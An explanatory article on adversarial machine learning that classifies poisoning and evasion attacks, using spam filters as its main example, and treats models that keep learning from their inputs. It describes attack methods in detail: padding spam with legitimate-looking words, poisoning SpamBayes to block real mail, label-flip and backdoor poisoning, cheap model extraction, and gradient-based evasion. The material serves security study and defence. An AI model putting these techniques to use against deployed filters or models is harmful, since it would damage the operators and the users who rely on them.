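# Poisoning and Evasion: How Attacks on Machine Learning Are Classified, and What Changes When the Model Keeps Learning

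## How a model is trained and used, and where an attacker can reach it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Its two oldest concerns are poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what a system learns, and evasion, in which an attacker disguises an input so that a trained system gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology report (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage. These stages overlap in the many deployed systems that keep learning from the inputs people send them.

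Spam filters are a good example of the problem because spammers are always trying to get past them, they often learn from the mail they sort, and they were among the first learning systems researchers poisoned. Vassilev and colleagues date the earliest poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against a spam filter.

### What a spam filter learns

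Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a model as the set of parameters and structure that a system needs to make predictions. The parameters are numbers the system learns from data rather than numbers a programmer chooses. The *Overview* in the manual for Stalwart, a mail server, describes a spam filter whose parameters are weights, one for each feature of a message, such as a word in the body or the domain of a link. The filter adds up the weights of the features it finds and converts the sum into a probability that the message is spam.

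To train such a model, the operator needs labelled examples: messages already marked as spam or as legitimate mail, which the trade calls ham. The training algorithm looks for parameters that bring the model's answers close to the labels, and it measures the distance with a loss function. Suppose the model gives a message a 72% probability of being spam. Under log loss, the usual choice for this kind of model, the loss is −ln 0.72, or about 0.33, if the label is spam. If the label is ham, the loss is −ln 0.28, or about 1.27. Training is the search for the model with the smallest total loss, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write as

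f* = argmin over f in F of Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is a message, yᵢ its label, ℓ the loss, F the set of models the algorithm can choose from, and f* the model it settles on.

Algorithms usually find the weights by making many small corrections. In the simplest version for a weighted-sum filter, a training message changes the weight of every word it contains by η(y − p), where p is the probability of spam the model gave the message, y is 1 for spam and 0 for ham, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. A ham message that scored 0.72 therefore lowers the weights of its own words and no others. This means that whoever writes a training message chooses which words' weights change, and whoever labels it chooses whether those weights rise or fall.

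Some filters are simpler still. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, studied SpamBayes, whose learned parameters are counts. For each word w the filter computes a raw spam score

P(w) = N_H·N_S(w) / (N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w))

where N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those that contain w. Take a training set with 1,000 messages of each kind, in which the word "invoice" appears in 10 spam messages and 90 ham messages. Its score is 0.10, a sign of innocent mail. Add 90 spam messages that contain "invoice", and the score rises to about 0.50, which is no evidence either way. (SpamBayes then pulls the scores of rare words towards a default value, but that matters little at these counts.)

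Deployment starts when the filter begins to sort mail that nobody has labelled. Researchers also call this stage inference or test time. The filter reads a message, computes a probability and files it accordingly. This computation doesn't require the parameters to change.

### Frozen models and models that keep learning

The people who run the filter decide whether its parameters change later. They can train it once and stop, which gives a frozen model, meaning a deployed model whose parameters do not change in response to the inputs it receives. Google's *Production ML systems*, a course for engineers, recommends this when the data really do not change over time, because it costs less and leaves ample time to check the model before release. In the course's example of what can go wrong, a model trained on flower purchases from July and August works for several months and then makes terrible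 predictions around Valentine's Day, and spam changes much faster than demand for flowers.

The common remedy is periodic retraining, in which the operator retrains the model at intervals on data that include inputs collected during use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes this as typical for spam filters, virus detectors and intrusion detectors. Nelson and colleagues assumed an organisation that retrains about once a week, while the Stalwart mail server retrains every 12 hours by default, according to its *Training* documentation. When a Stalwart user moves a message into the Junk folder, the server stores it as a spam sample, which doesn't affect the model until the next run. An administrator can stop scheduled training by setting the interval to null, which can leave the filter frozen.

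In online learning, the model updates after each new example or small batch instead of waiting for periodic retraining. SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, comes close to this. As it scans incoming mail, it automatically trains on messages with very high or very low scores. The word "online" is used loosely. Google's course applies it to any model that engineers retrain frequently, and Huang and colleagues apply it to periodic retraining as well. The delay before retraining matters for security because it gives the defender time to act. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of defending Google's services against abuse, Bursztein (2018) advises operators to compare each newly trained classifier with the previous one, and to launch it only if it performs accurately on a curated set of attacks and normal content. A filter that learns while it scans has no such delay before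 each change takes effect.

An updating model is one whose parameters change, immediately or later, because of inputs it received in use. Periodic retraining and online learning both produce updating models.

### The assumption an attacker breaks

Training can only reduce the loss on messages that have already arrived, whereas users care about the messages still to come. The stationarity assumption connects the two. It holds that training data and later data come from the same distribution, which roughly means that people will keep sending the same sorts of mail in the same proportions. If that is true, a model that does well on a large training set should do about as well next month. Google's glossary compares a slightly stronger assumption, that the data are also independent of one another, to the ideal gas in physics, because it is useful in calculations but almost never exactly true.

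Unlike flower buyers, who break stationarity by accident, attackers do it on purpose. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) point out in *The security of machine learning* that an attacker needs only some control over either the training data or the later data. A spammer can word new spam differently from the messages the filter learned from, or get messages into the training set so that the filter learns from mail unlike the mail it will have to sort.

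Retraining is the standard remedy for drift, but it also gives an attacker a way to influence the model. Barreno and colleagues argued in 2006 that because an online learner by definition changes its predictions over time, an attacker has a chance to shape the change, and that slow shaping may be hard to detect. They made this argument without measuring how much damage an attacker could do.

### Evasion, poisoning, and an email that looks like both

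In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model gives the wrong output on it, without changing the model's parameters. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that when an email contained the same attachment part several times, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer added an invisible first part full of reputable domain names, hoping the filter would classify the message as legitimate.

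In a poisoning attack, the attacker influences the data or updates a model learns from so that its later behaviour changes. The damage appears on later inputs, which may include ones the attacker never touched. Bursztein reports that spammer groups tried to throw off Gmail's filter by marking massive amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

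An attacker usually cannot get at an existing training database, as *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* observes, but may be able to poison the model by supplying new data that the defender collects for training. Against a spam filter, that can mean sending an email. Some poisoning emails are harmless in themselves, so sending them involves no evasion. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, a spammer plans a campaign with the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends innocent mail that says "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages contain the same words, so a filter that checks only individual words cannot tell them apart. If it retrains on the innocent version before the campaign begins, it may let the sales pitch through.

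Now take a more ordinary trick. A spammer pads a sales pitch with "invoice" and other words that are common in the recipient's legitimate mail, and the filter lets the message through. So far this is plain evasion. What happens next depends on the recipient and the software. If the recipient deletes the message, a Stalwart server creates no training sample and the filter stays as it was. If the recipient moves it to Junk, the message becomes a spam sample, and after the next training run "invoice" looks more suspicious than before, to the cost of people who send real invoices. SpamAssassin might do the reverse. If the message scores below 0.1 on the rules that count for automatic learning, the default settings feed it in as legitimate mail during the scan, and the same pitch becomes easier to deliver next time. (The learned component's own verdict does not count towards that score, so fooling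 that component alone is not enough.)

The text of the email is identical in all these cases. It fits the definition of evasion when the filter scores it, and in the last two cases it seems to fit the definition of poisoning as well. Sometimes a message must evade the filter before it can poison it. Nelson and colleagues consider a victim who retrains only on the filter's mistakes, so an attack email must fool the current filter to get into the training set.

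The term "poisoning" was used loosely early on. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) used it for adding words to spam, although the added words can get spam past a filter that never learns from them. Five years later, Huang and colleagues wrote of adversaries who "poison the learner's classifications", and gave as examples both a spam message disguised as normal mail and data that corrupt the filter when it is retrained.

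### Saying who the attacker is

Before judging whether a spam filter is secure, researchers write a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Published taxonomies divide each of these much more finely, but the spam filter example is enough to show why all three matter.

The attacker's goal may be to get an advertisement into an inbox, or to keep something out, as when a company bidding for a contract wants its rivals' bids to land in the victim's spam folder. The attacker's knowledge may be limited to what language the victim reads, or the attacker may be able to guess much of the wording of one particular email. Capabilities cover what the attacker can control. Nelson and colleagues let their attacker write any text in the body of an email but not choose its headers, and they assumed that every attack email would be labeled "spam" in the training data.

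Under those conditions they sent SpamBayes emails filled with words that legitimate mail was likely to contain. When the attacker controlled about 1% of a 10,000-message training set, emails built from a list of 90,000 words taken from Usenet newsgroups made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, counting messages it marked "unsure". The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat more efficient than it was, because the emails were enormous. When they made up 2% of the messages, they held about 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as the entire original dataset. An attacker who knew more about a particular email could target it. By guessing 30% of the target's words and sending 300 attack emails, the researchers changed how the filter classified 60% of their 20 targets.

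These results seem to conflict with the advice in Virus Bulletin that operators should retrain regularly, which cited research in which retraining stopped every attack tested, even when the retraining data were poisoned. The attackers' different goals probably explain much of the discrepancy. Training a filter to treat padded messages as spam thwarts a spammer who wants those messages delivered, but it helps an attacker who wants legitimate mail blocked.

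If a model keeps updating, its threat model must also specify whether the attacker's inputs can reach the training data and who or what will label them. Stalwart's *Learning* explains that the server automatically treats anything sent to its spam traps, addresses that exist only to attract junk, as a spam sample, so an outsider who discovers one can make the filter learn any text as spam. An attacker with an account on the server could choose the label by moving messages into or out of the Junk folder, and this would partly affect every other user because Stalwart shares weights between them. A frozen filter isn't vulnerable to either attack, but an administrator who turns on scheduled training exposes it to both, even if the attacker has gained no new access.

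## What attackers want, know and control: the axes of the research taxonomies

Many threat models in the research literature descend from a taxonomy that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, developed between 2006 and 2011. Barreno and colleagues introduced it in 2006, using a network intrusion detector as their example. Their 2010 paper applied it in detail to spam filters, and Huang and colleagues extended it in 2011. The taxonomy classifies attacks along three axes: influence, security violation and specificity.

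### Three axes and eight classes

The influence axis describes whether the attacker affects what the model learns. A causative attack does so through control over training data. An exploratory attack exploits mistakes the model already makes, without affecting training.

The security violation is the kind of harm. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the classifier, so it relies on false negatives. An availability attack makes the system useless to its legitimate users, usually through false positives. (The 2006 and 2011 versions count both kinds of error towards availability, as long as there are enough of them to make the system unusable.)

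Specificity runs from targeted attacks, which concern one input or a few, to indiscriminate attacks, in which almost any error serves the attacker's purpose. The Berkeley authors call this a spectrum, but they use two options on each axis, which gives eight classes. The 2010 paper illustrates these classes with spam.

| | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: the user loses legitimate mail |
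|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Mis-train the filter to pass one particular spam message | Mis-train the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Mis-train the filter to pass any one of several spam messages | Mis-train the filter to block legitimate mail in general |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam message | Flood one chosen inbox with unwanted replies |
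| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise whichever spam message will get through | Flood any of several inboxes with unwanted replies |

Unlike the other attacks, the two flooding attacks would work just as well against a mail server with no learning component. The spammer puts the victim's address in the "From" field of a large campaign, and the victim's inbox fills up with bounce messages, vacation replies and angry complaints. Barreno and colleagues acknowledge that exploratory availability attacks on the learning part of a system are uncommon, and suspect that attackers who cannot influence training have easier ways to cause a denial of service.

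The goals can also overlap. A spammer might run an availability attack to get advertisements delivered, because a user who loses enough real mail to the filter is likely to switch it off.

Huang and colleagues added a third violation, privacy, in which the attacker infers confidential information from the model's responses. That brings the number of classes to twelve. Most privacy attacks are exploratory, but Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, imagined a causative one against a detector of malicious PDF files. The attacker adds malicious PDFs with a particular author's marks to the training data, then checks whether the detector flags other PDFs with those marks, which may reveal something about who wrote the other training files. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of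 poisoning, knew of no poisoning attack that violated privacy. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, cite studies that demonstrated such attacks, in which poisoning made it easier to tell whether a given record had been in the training data.

"Targeted" has picked up other meanings since 2006. An attack meant to make a car misread one particular stop sign is targeted in the Berkeley sense, whatever the car mistakes the sign for. Other researchers call an attack targeted if it aims at a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit". Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field's first decade, call the first idea attack specificity and the second error specificity. Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, use "targeted" for an attack on a specific learning algorithm or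 architecture.

### Retraining in the original scheme

The definitions of the three axes don't mention time, and the Berkeley group did not assume that training ends before an attack begins. In a short subsection on online learning, the 2006 paper warns that the learner's flexibility may make causative attacks simpler. In the 2010 example of the innocent "watch" emails, the filter also retrains periodically.

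By 2011 Huang and colleagues were describing the whole taxonomy as one for attacks on online learning algorithms. They called repeated retraining perhaps the least understood aspect of learning in adversarial environments, partly because the current model often selects or labels some of the data used to train the next model.

Their formal model of an attack is much simpler than this discussion. It is a game with one round of training followed by one round of evaluation, and a footnote defers periodic retraining to a later subsection. A reader who saw only the game would think of training and evaluation as two separate stages, and later papers adopted roughly this view.

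### What the attacker can change

The influence axis records whether an attacker can affect training, but not how much. Huang and colleagues describe two ways to set a limit. In one, the insertion model, the attacker creates a small number of data points and can put anything in them. This suits spam, because a spammer writes whole messages but can get only a limited number into the training set. A researcher can then measure the attack by the number of messages it needs.

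In their alteration model, the attacker can change many or all data points, but only slightly. They used it for a detector that monitors traffic on the links of a backbone network and flags unusual patterns. Each data point summarises everybody's traffic over a period, so an attacker cannot create one from scratch but can add junk traffic to many. In one experiment, the attacker could see the traffic at a single entry point and added enough junk during a week of training to raise average link traffic by 10%. The chance that a later denial-of-service attack would escape detection rose from 3.67% to 28%.

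The two systems also differ in how much an attacker can change each feature. An email either contains a word or doesn't, which limits how much one message can affect that word's score, but a single message can contain thousands of words. The network detector had only 54 features, one per link, and an attacker could change a few of them enormously, up to the capacity of the link. Attackers cannot change some features at all, such as the information that mail servers add to an email in transit.

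In theory, a small share of the training set is enough to do damage. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Kearns and Li, in which the attacker has arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples. If the learner is supposed to reach an error rate of at most ε, the attacker can in general prevent this when

β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For a target error rate of 1%, the threshold is about 0.99% of the examples. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't follow that an attacker who controls 1% of the data can ruin a particular filter.

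An attacker's control over labels matters as much as control over content. Huang and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect users of a spam filter for an individual or small organisation to mark spam as legitimate, since they have no reason to sabotage their own mail. It is easier to trick them into marking a scrambled message full of ordinary words as spam, because it looks like junk. Huang and colleagues made an exception for webmail, where many users may be malicious. Spammers exploited this in Gmail by marking their own mail as "not spam".

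An attacker who can change only the labels carries out what Cinà and colleagues call a label-flip attack. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the examples but not their labels, which may come from human experts or an automated procedure. Most outsiders who send inputs to a model that keeps learning are probably in this position.

Attackers also differ in whether they can only add data or can also modify what is already there. Xiong and colleagues rank an attacker's access from weak to strong, starting with reading data, then injecting new samples, then modifying existing ones. Someone who uses a deployed model can usually inject samples but not modify them. Web data is an exception because large image datasets often consist of links, so anyone who buys an expired domain that a dataset links to can replace images already in it. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training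 data, cites a study showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% (about 40,000 images) of a dataset such as LAION-400M this way.

Some attackers need no access to the data. Cinà and colleagues include the case of a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a model. The company can return a model with a backdoor, which makes it misbehave whenever a chosen trigger appears in an input. The customer may check the model's accuracy before accepting it, so the model also has to perform well on ordinary inputs.

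### What the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as

θ = (D, X, f, w)

where D is the training data, X the set of features, f the learning algorithm and w the learned parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. A grey-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm but has to approximate the rest, which the authors mark with hats: (D̂, X, f, ŵ). Such an attacker collects similar data, trains a surrogate model on it, and develops the attack against the surrogate in the hope that it will also work on the real one. A black-box attacker has to approximate everything, but can send the model queries and see its answers.

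Even a black-box attacker knows something about the target model. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that analyzes how programs behave when they run. Padding a malicious file with code that never executes has no effect on this detector, so the attacker must at least know what kind of features it uses.

Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, use "black-box" for an attacker who knows the features but cannot query the model. Biggio and Roli, who also co-wrote that paper, had called something very similar "grey-box" a year earlier. Cinà and colleagues accommodate both usages by dividing black-box attacks into transfer attacks, which use a surrogate model, and query attacks. They also consider whether the attacker knows in advance which inputs the model should misclassify, since a poisoning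 attack built around one image may not affect others.

Huang and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. They base this on Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. Parameters can be hard to keep secret too. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) copied most of the simple linear classifiers they attacked using queries worth $0.09 at Amazon's prices. When the server randomised some of its answers as a defence, the price rose to $3.65. A black-box attacker can therefore gain nearly white-box knowledge of models this simple for very little money.

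Huang and colleagues point out that retraining can counter an attacker's efforts to learn about a detector and adapt to it. Xiong and colleagues observe that retraining also gives outsiders a way to attack without much knowledge, although they will find it harder to choose their inputs well if they don't know the trained model.

### From causative and exploratory to poisoning and evasion

The Berkeley names for influence, "causative" and "exploratory", have mostly given way to "poisoning" and "evasion". In 2014 Biggio and colleagues used the newer pair for the attacks they carried out and the older pair to explain the taxonomy. In 2017 Biggio and Roli defined a causative attacker as one who can manipulate both training and test data and an exploratory attacker as one who can manipulate only test data, and noted that these scenarios are "more commonly known as" poisoning and evasion. Demontis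 and colleagues repeated this in almost the same words. When Cinà and colleagues set out an attacker's capabilities in 2022, they dropped the older pair and described poisoning as an attack staged at training time.

The new names are easier to understand than the old ones, but they do not mean exactly the same thing. *Security Matters*, a survey from 2018, still treated poisoning as one typical kind of causative attack. More importantly, *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) states that causative attacks may involve training data alone or both training and test data.

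Some attacks need both poisoning and evasion. In an attack on Polygraph, a program that learned to recognise computer worms, the attackers put an irrelevant feature into all the malicious samples the program trained on. Once Polygraph had learned to treat this feature as a necessary sign of a worm, they left it out and their worms got through. Backdoors planted through training data also require poisoned data first and an input with the trigger later. The Berkeley scheme classifies both attacks as causative. Papers that divide attacks into poisoning and evasion differ on where to put backdoors. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) describes them as a combination of the two, while *Divided We Fall* (2025) lists them as a separate type.

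The older scheme can also classify the padded sales pitch that fools a spam filter today and becomes training data tonight. The attack is causative because the sender has influenced learning, even though the same message also got past the filter.

"Exploratory" lost even more of its meaning when it was replaced by "evasion". In 2006 it meant discovering information about the learner, for example by probing it. In 2010 it meant exploiting misclassifications, and in 2011 it again meant discovering information. Evasion covers only the 2010 meaning. Copying a model through queries is an exploratory attack under the other two definitions, but it isn't evasion because it causes no errors.

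Later papers use "exploratory" in different ways. *Security Theater* (2018) keeps the broad sense and counts both mimicry and reverse engineering as exploratory. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) has a single category of "evasive or exploratory" attacks, but adds that evasive attacks can also be exploratory if the aim is to gather information. *Divided We Fall* reserves the word for attacks on privacy. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025), exploratory attackers want both to learn about the model and to avoid detection. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) defines exploratory attacks as those that aim to degrade the learned model over time, which sounds like poisoning, but the attack it describes is probing followed by evasion.

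For models that keep learning, the biggest change in the taxonomies is that they came to classify attacks by timing instead of influence. Biggio and Roli summarise the 2006 paper as a classification of attacks "at training and at test time", although that paper defined its terms differently. Cinà and colleagues go further by equating training time with the period before deployment when they sort defences. Yet the first real case of poisoning they mention is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was supposed to learn language from its users and learned offensive statements instead. Tay was already talking to the public, so by their own division the best-known example of poisoning took place at test time.

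### Taxonomies of 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not settled on one vocabulary. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) says that researchers have borrowed or adapted terms from image classification. It warns that inconsistent terminology may lead to duplicated work, and proposes its own terms. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) divides poisoning attacks along seven dimensions but still treats them as a threat to the training phase. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) still uses the Berkeley terms, alongside a separate division into training and testing attacks.

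Papers can cite the same source for different definitions of poisoning. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) cites the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for the view that poisoning is a training-time attack. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) cites NIST for a definition that covers "training or inference data". The broader definition suits that paper's subject, a detector that looks up documents while it works, but it is hard to reconcile with NIST's taxonomy, which places poisoning in the training stage.

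*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, a 2026 taxonomy for brain-computer interfaces, adds a class between training-time and inference-time attacks. It covers attacks on the deployment and retraining infrastructure, which exploit the routine updates these devices need. The new class at least allows for changes to deployed models, but because it is defined by infrastructure, it isn't clear that it would include an attacker who only supplies misleading inputs.

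Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, separate the attacker's entry point (training data or prompt) from the phase of the attack (learning or inference). Most attacks enter through the training data during learning or through the prompt during inference. But the scheme also seems to allow an attacker to enter through the training data during inference, by sending a deployed model something that its operator will later train on. The authors do not discuss this combination.

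Wang and Luan classify attacks by direction, such as data to model or model to data. The data-to-model class includes both poisoning and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to ignore its safety rules without changing its parameters. The paper puts adversarial samples, the standard tool of evasion, in the data-to-data class. Jailbreaks and adversarial samples are therefore in different classes, even though both work by altering the input to a finished model. The scheme may be useful for tracing how attacks feed into each other, which is its purpose, but a defender cannot use it to determine whether an attack will outlast the input that carried it.

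### Three ways to draw the line

These disagreements arise from the use of three criteria for distinguishing poisoning from evasion: when the attacker acts, what data the attacker controls, and whether the learned function changes. Many definitions mix them. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) defines causative attacks by the data they affect and exploratory attacks by when they affect the model. *SAGE* places poisoning in the training phase and adds that evasion doesn't corrupt the model itself. The three criteria agree when training ends before deployment and the attacker works through data, so mixing them is harmless in that case, but in other cases they lead to different classifications of the same attack.

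| Case | When the attacker acts | What data the attacker controls | Whether the learned function changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spammer sends a padded message to a frozen filter | Evasion | Evasion | Evasion |
| An attacker adds mislabelled messages before the first training run | Poisoning | Poisoning | Poisoning |
| A padded message fools a deployed filter, which later trains on it | Evasion, if training time ends at release | Poisoning | Evasion at first, then poisoning |
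| The same message fools the filter, but the operator discards it before training | Evasion | Depends on whether stored messages count as training data | Evasion |
| A contractor tampers with the training procedure and leaves the data alone | Poisoning | No clear answer | Poisoning |

Timing is the easiest criterion to apply, since operators know when they released a model, but "training time" is ambiguous. If it means the period before release, nothing that users send to a deployed model can be poisoning, and Tay was not poisoned. If it means any time the learning algorithm runs, Tay was poisoned, but a model that updates after every input is always at training time, so timing no longer separates poisoning from evasion. Xiong and colleagues try to avoid this problem by listing retraining as a separate phase. However, their attacker still acts during normal operation, by sending inputs that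 the system will learn from later.

Defenders can assess an attacker's control over data before any attack happens. They only need to ask who can get something into the training set, which a threat model has to establish anyway. But this criterion describes what attackers could do rather than what they did. Under Biggio and Roli's definition, a spammer who can influence training counts as causative even if the filter never learns from the spam. If a system stores its inputs for retraining, test data and training data are largely the same messages, so an attacker who controls one usually controls part of the other.

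The Berkeley group's distinction is closest to asking whether the learned function changes. Their 2010 paper describes an exploratory attacker as one who "does not influence the learned classifier", regardless of when the attack takes place. This criterion classifies the contractor correctly, and under it one email can count as evasion when the filter misjudges it and as poisoning once it has changed the filter. It is harder to check because it requires comparing the model with the one that training would have produced without the attacker's input. Barreno and colleagues made such comparisons for a spam filter by training it with and without a suspect message, but doing this for every input to a large model would take a great deal of computation.

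The criterion is also too broad on its own. Every email a filter trains on changes it a little, and most senders are not attackers, so a definition of poisoning has to mention an attacker or a harmful purpose. The criterion also leaves open what belongs to the learned function. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that the word "poisoning" is insufficient because attackers now poison very different things, including a language model's training data, the documents it looks up and the memories it stores. Only the training data is used to set the model's parameters, but all three can affect its later answers.

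## Evasion and poisoning as two optimisation problems

An evasion attacker treats the model's parameters as fixed and searches for an input that the model gets wrong. A poisoning attacker searches for training data, and training on each candidate produces different parameters. Demontis and colleagues write both attacks as a search for the point that best serves the attacker's objective, which makes them easy to compare.

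### Evasion: a search over inputs

For an attacker who knows the model, evasion is the problem

max over x′ of ℓ(y, x′, w)

subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ r and a ≤ x′ ≤ b

Here x is the original input, written as a list of numbers such as pixel values or word counts, and x′ is the altered version. The correct label is y, the model's parameters are w, and the loss is ℓ. Training adjusts w to lower the loss, but the attacker cannot change w and so must raise the loss by changing x′.

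The first constraint limits the alteration to a distance r, and p determines how to measure that distance. With p = 2 it is the ordinary straight-line distance. With p = ∞ only the largest change to any one feature counts, so an attacker can alter every pixel of a photo as long as each change is small. With p = 1 the changes add up, which favours large changes to a few pixels and leaves a salt-and-pepper effect. The second constraint keeps each feature between a lower bound a and an upper bound b, such as 0 and 255 for a pixel. Setting both bounds to a feature's original value prevents the attacker from changing it, which is how one would represent the headers that mail servers add to an email in transit.

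The problem is usually solved by gradient ascent. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input contains one number per feature, the rate at which the loss rises as that feature increases. The attacker starts at x, takes a step in the direction of the gradient, and moves to the nearest permitted point if the step ends outside the permitted region. The attacker then recomputes the gradient and repeats the process until the loss stops rising. In the experiments of Demontis and colleagues, this typically took about a hundred rounds. The search can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so against nonlinear classifiers Demontis and colleagues also ran it from a second starting point.

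Suppose the weighted-sum spam filter gives a spam message a 72% probability of being spam. The gradient of the loss for each word is −0.28 times the word's weight, so adding the words with the most negative weights raises the loss fastest. If the spammer can add two words, and the best candidates are "invoice" with a weight of −0.8 and "meeting" with −0.6, this familiar padding trick lowers the message's total from 0.94 to −0.46 and its spam probability to 39%. Because the filter is linear, the gradient ranks the words in the same order wherever the attacker starts, so one calculation is enough. A neural network's gradient changes from point to point, so the attacker needs many small steps.

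The gradient also gives a rough measure of how vulnerable a model is. Over short distances the loss is nearly linear, so for p = 2 the best attack raises it by about r times the length of the gradient. An attacker who must use a surrogate model gets only a fraction of this increase, equal to the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. If the two gradients are 60 degrees apart, the attack raises the loss about half as much.

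Real attackers often don't use optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool the model, which attackers had made by simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. The formula is more useful for finding out how badly a model can fail than for predicting what a typical attacker will do.

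### Poisoning: a search with training inside it

The poisoning problem has two levels:

max over x′ of Σⱼ ℓ(yⱼ, xⱼ, w*)

subject to w* = argmin over w of J(D ∪ {(x′, y)}, w)

The second line is the defender's ordinary training run. D is the clean training set, (x′, y) is the poisoned example with its label, and J is whatever the training algorithm minimises, usually the average loss plus a penalty for complexity. Training produces the parameters w*. The first line adds up the trained model's loss on a set of clean examples (xⱼ, yⱼ), which the attacker does not alter. An attacker who wants to ruin the model in general uses a broad sample of clean examples, while one who wants to block a rival's bid can use just the email containing that bid. An attacker with more than one poisoned example to place can optimise them one at a time.

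In the evasion problem, x′ appears directly in the loss, so the gradient with respect to x′ is easy to compute. It is harder to compute in the poisoning problem because x′ affects the loss only through the trained parameters w*, so the attacker has to know how w* would change if the poisoned example were slightly different.

For some models this is simple. SpamBayes learns by counting words, so an attacker can work out what 90 extra spam messages containing "invoice" would do to the word's score without training anything. For models such as logistic regression, Demontis and colleagues use the fact that at the end of training the gradient of J with respect to w is zero. It has to remain zero as the poisoned example changes, and this condition determines how w* moves. If L is the sum in the first line, its gradient with respect to the poisoned example is

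∇ₓ′L = −(∇ₓ′∇_w J)(∇²_w J)⁻¹ ∇_w L

From right to left, the factors describe how the parameters affect the clean loss, the curvature of the training objective, and how the poisoned example affects the training gradient. The curvature matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with a million parameters it has a trillion entries. The attacker also has to find a new w* whenever x′ changes, which in the simplest version means retraining the model at every step.

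An exact solution is infeasible for deep neural networks. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* that the attacker would have to trace the effect of x′ through the entire training procedure to take a single optimisation step. They cite a shortcut that follows only a few steps of training, but its inventors found that it didn't work against deep networks. Another shortcut estimates how much each training example influences the finished model, but these estimates are unreliable for deep networks.

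### The same difference as a game

In 2010, Barreno and colleagues described the two kinds of attack as games between a defender and an attacker, using their older terms "exploratory" and "causative". The table lists each side's moves.

| Step | Exploratory game | Causative game |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's choice | A learning algorithm H | The same |
| Attacker's choice | A procedure A_E for producing later inputs | A_E, and a procedure A_T for producing training data |
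| Training data | The training set X comes from a distribution the attacker does not control | A_T determines the distribution that X comes from |
| Training | H produces the classifier f from X | The same |
| Later inputs | A_E, which may use X and f, determines the distribution of the evaluation set E | The same |
| Score | The players add up the costs of f's answers on E | The same |

The only difference is A_T, which gives the attacker one extra move before training. If A_T leaves the training data unchanged, the causative game becomes the exploratory one. So in 2011 Huang and colleagues combined the two into a single game, in which an exploratory attacker doesn't use the training procedure.

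Poisoning is difficult partly because of the order of the moves. A_E can depend on the finished classifier, so an evasion attacker may be able to query it and revise an input that fails. A_T runs before the classifier exists, so a poisoning attacker has to predict what training will do.

A causative attacker still has A_E but may have no use for it. For example, the people who poisoned SpamBayes to block legitimate mail did not control that mail. Barreno and colleagues mention repeating the game, with both players remembering earlier rounds, but the moves they list do not include using one round's inputs as the next round's training set.

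### How much malicious data prevents learning

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li proved that malicious training examples can prevent learning once their share β reaches ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the target error rate. For ε = 0.1, this threshold is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

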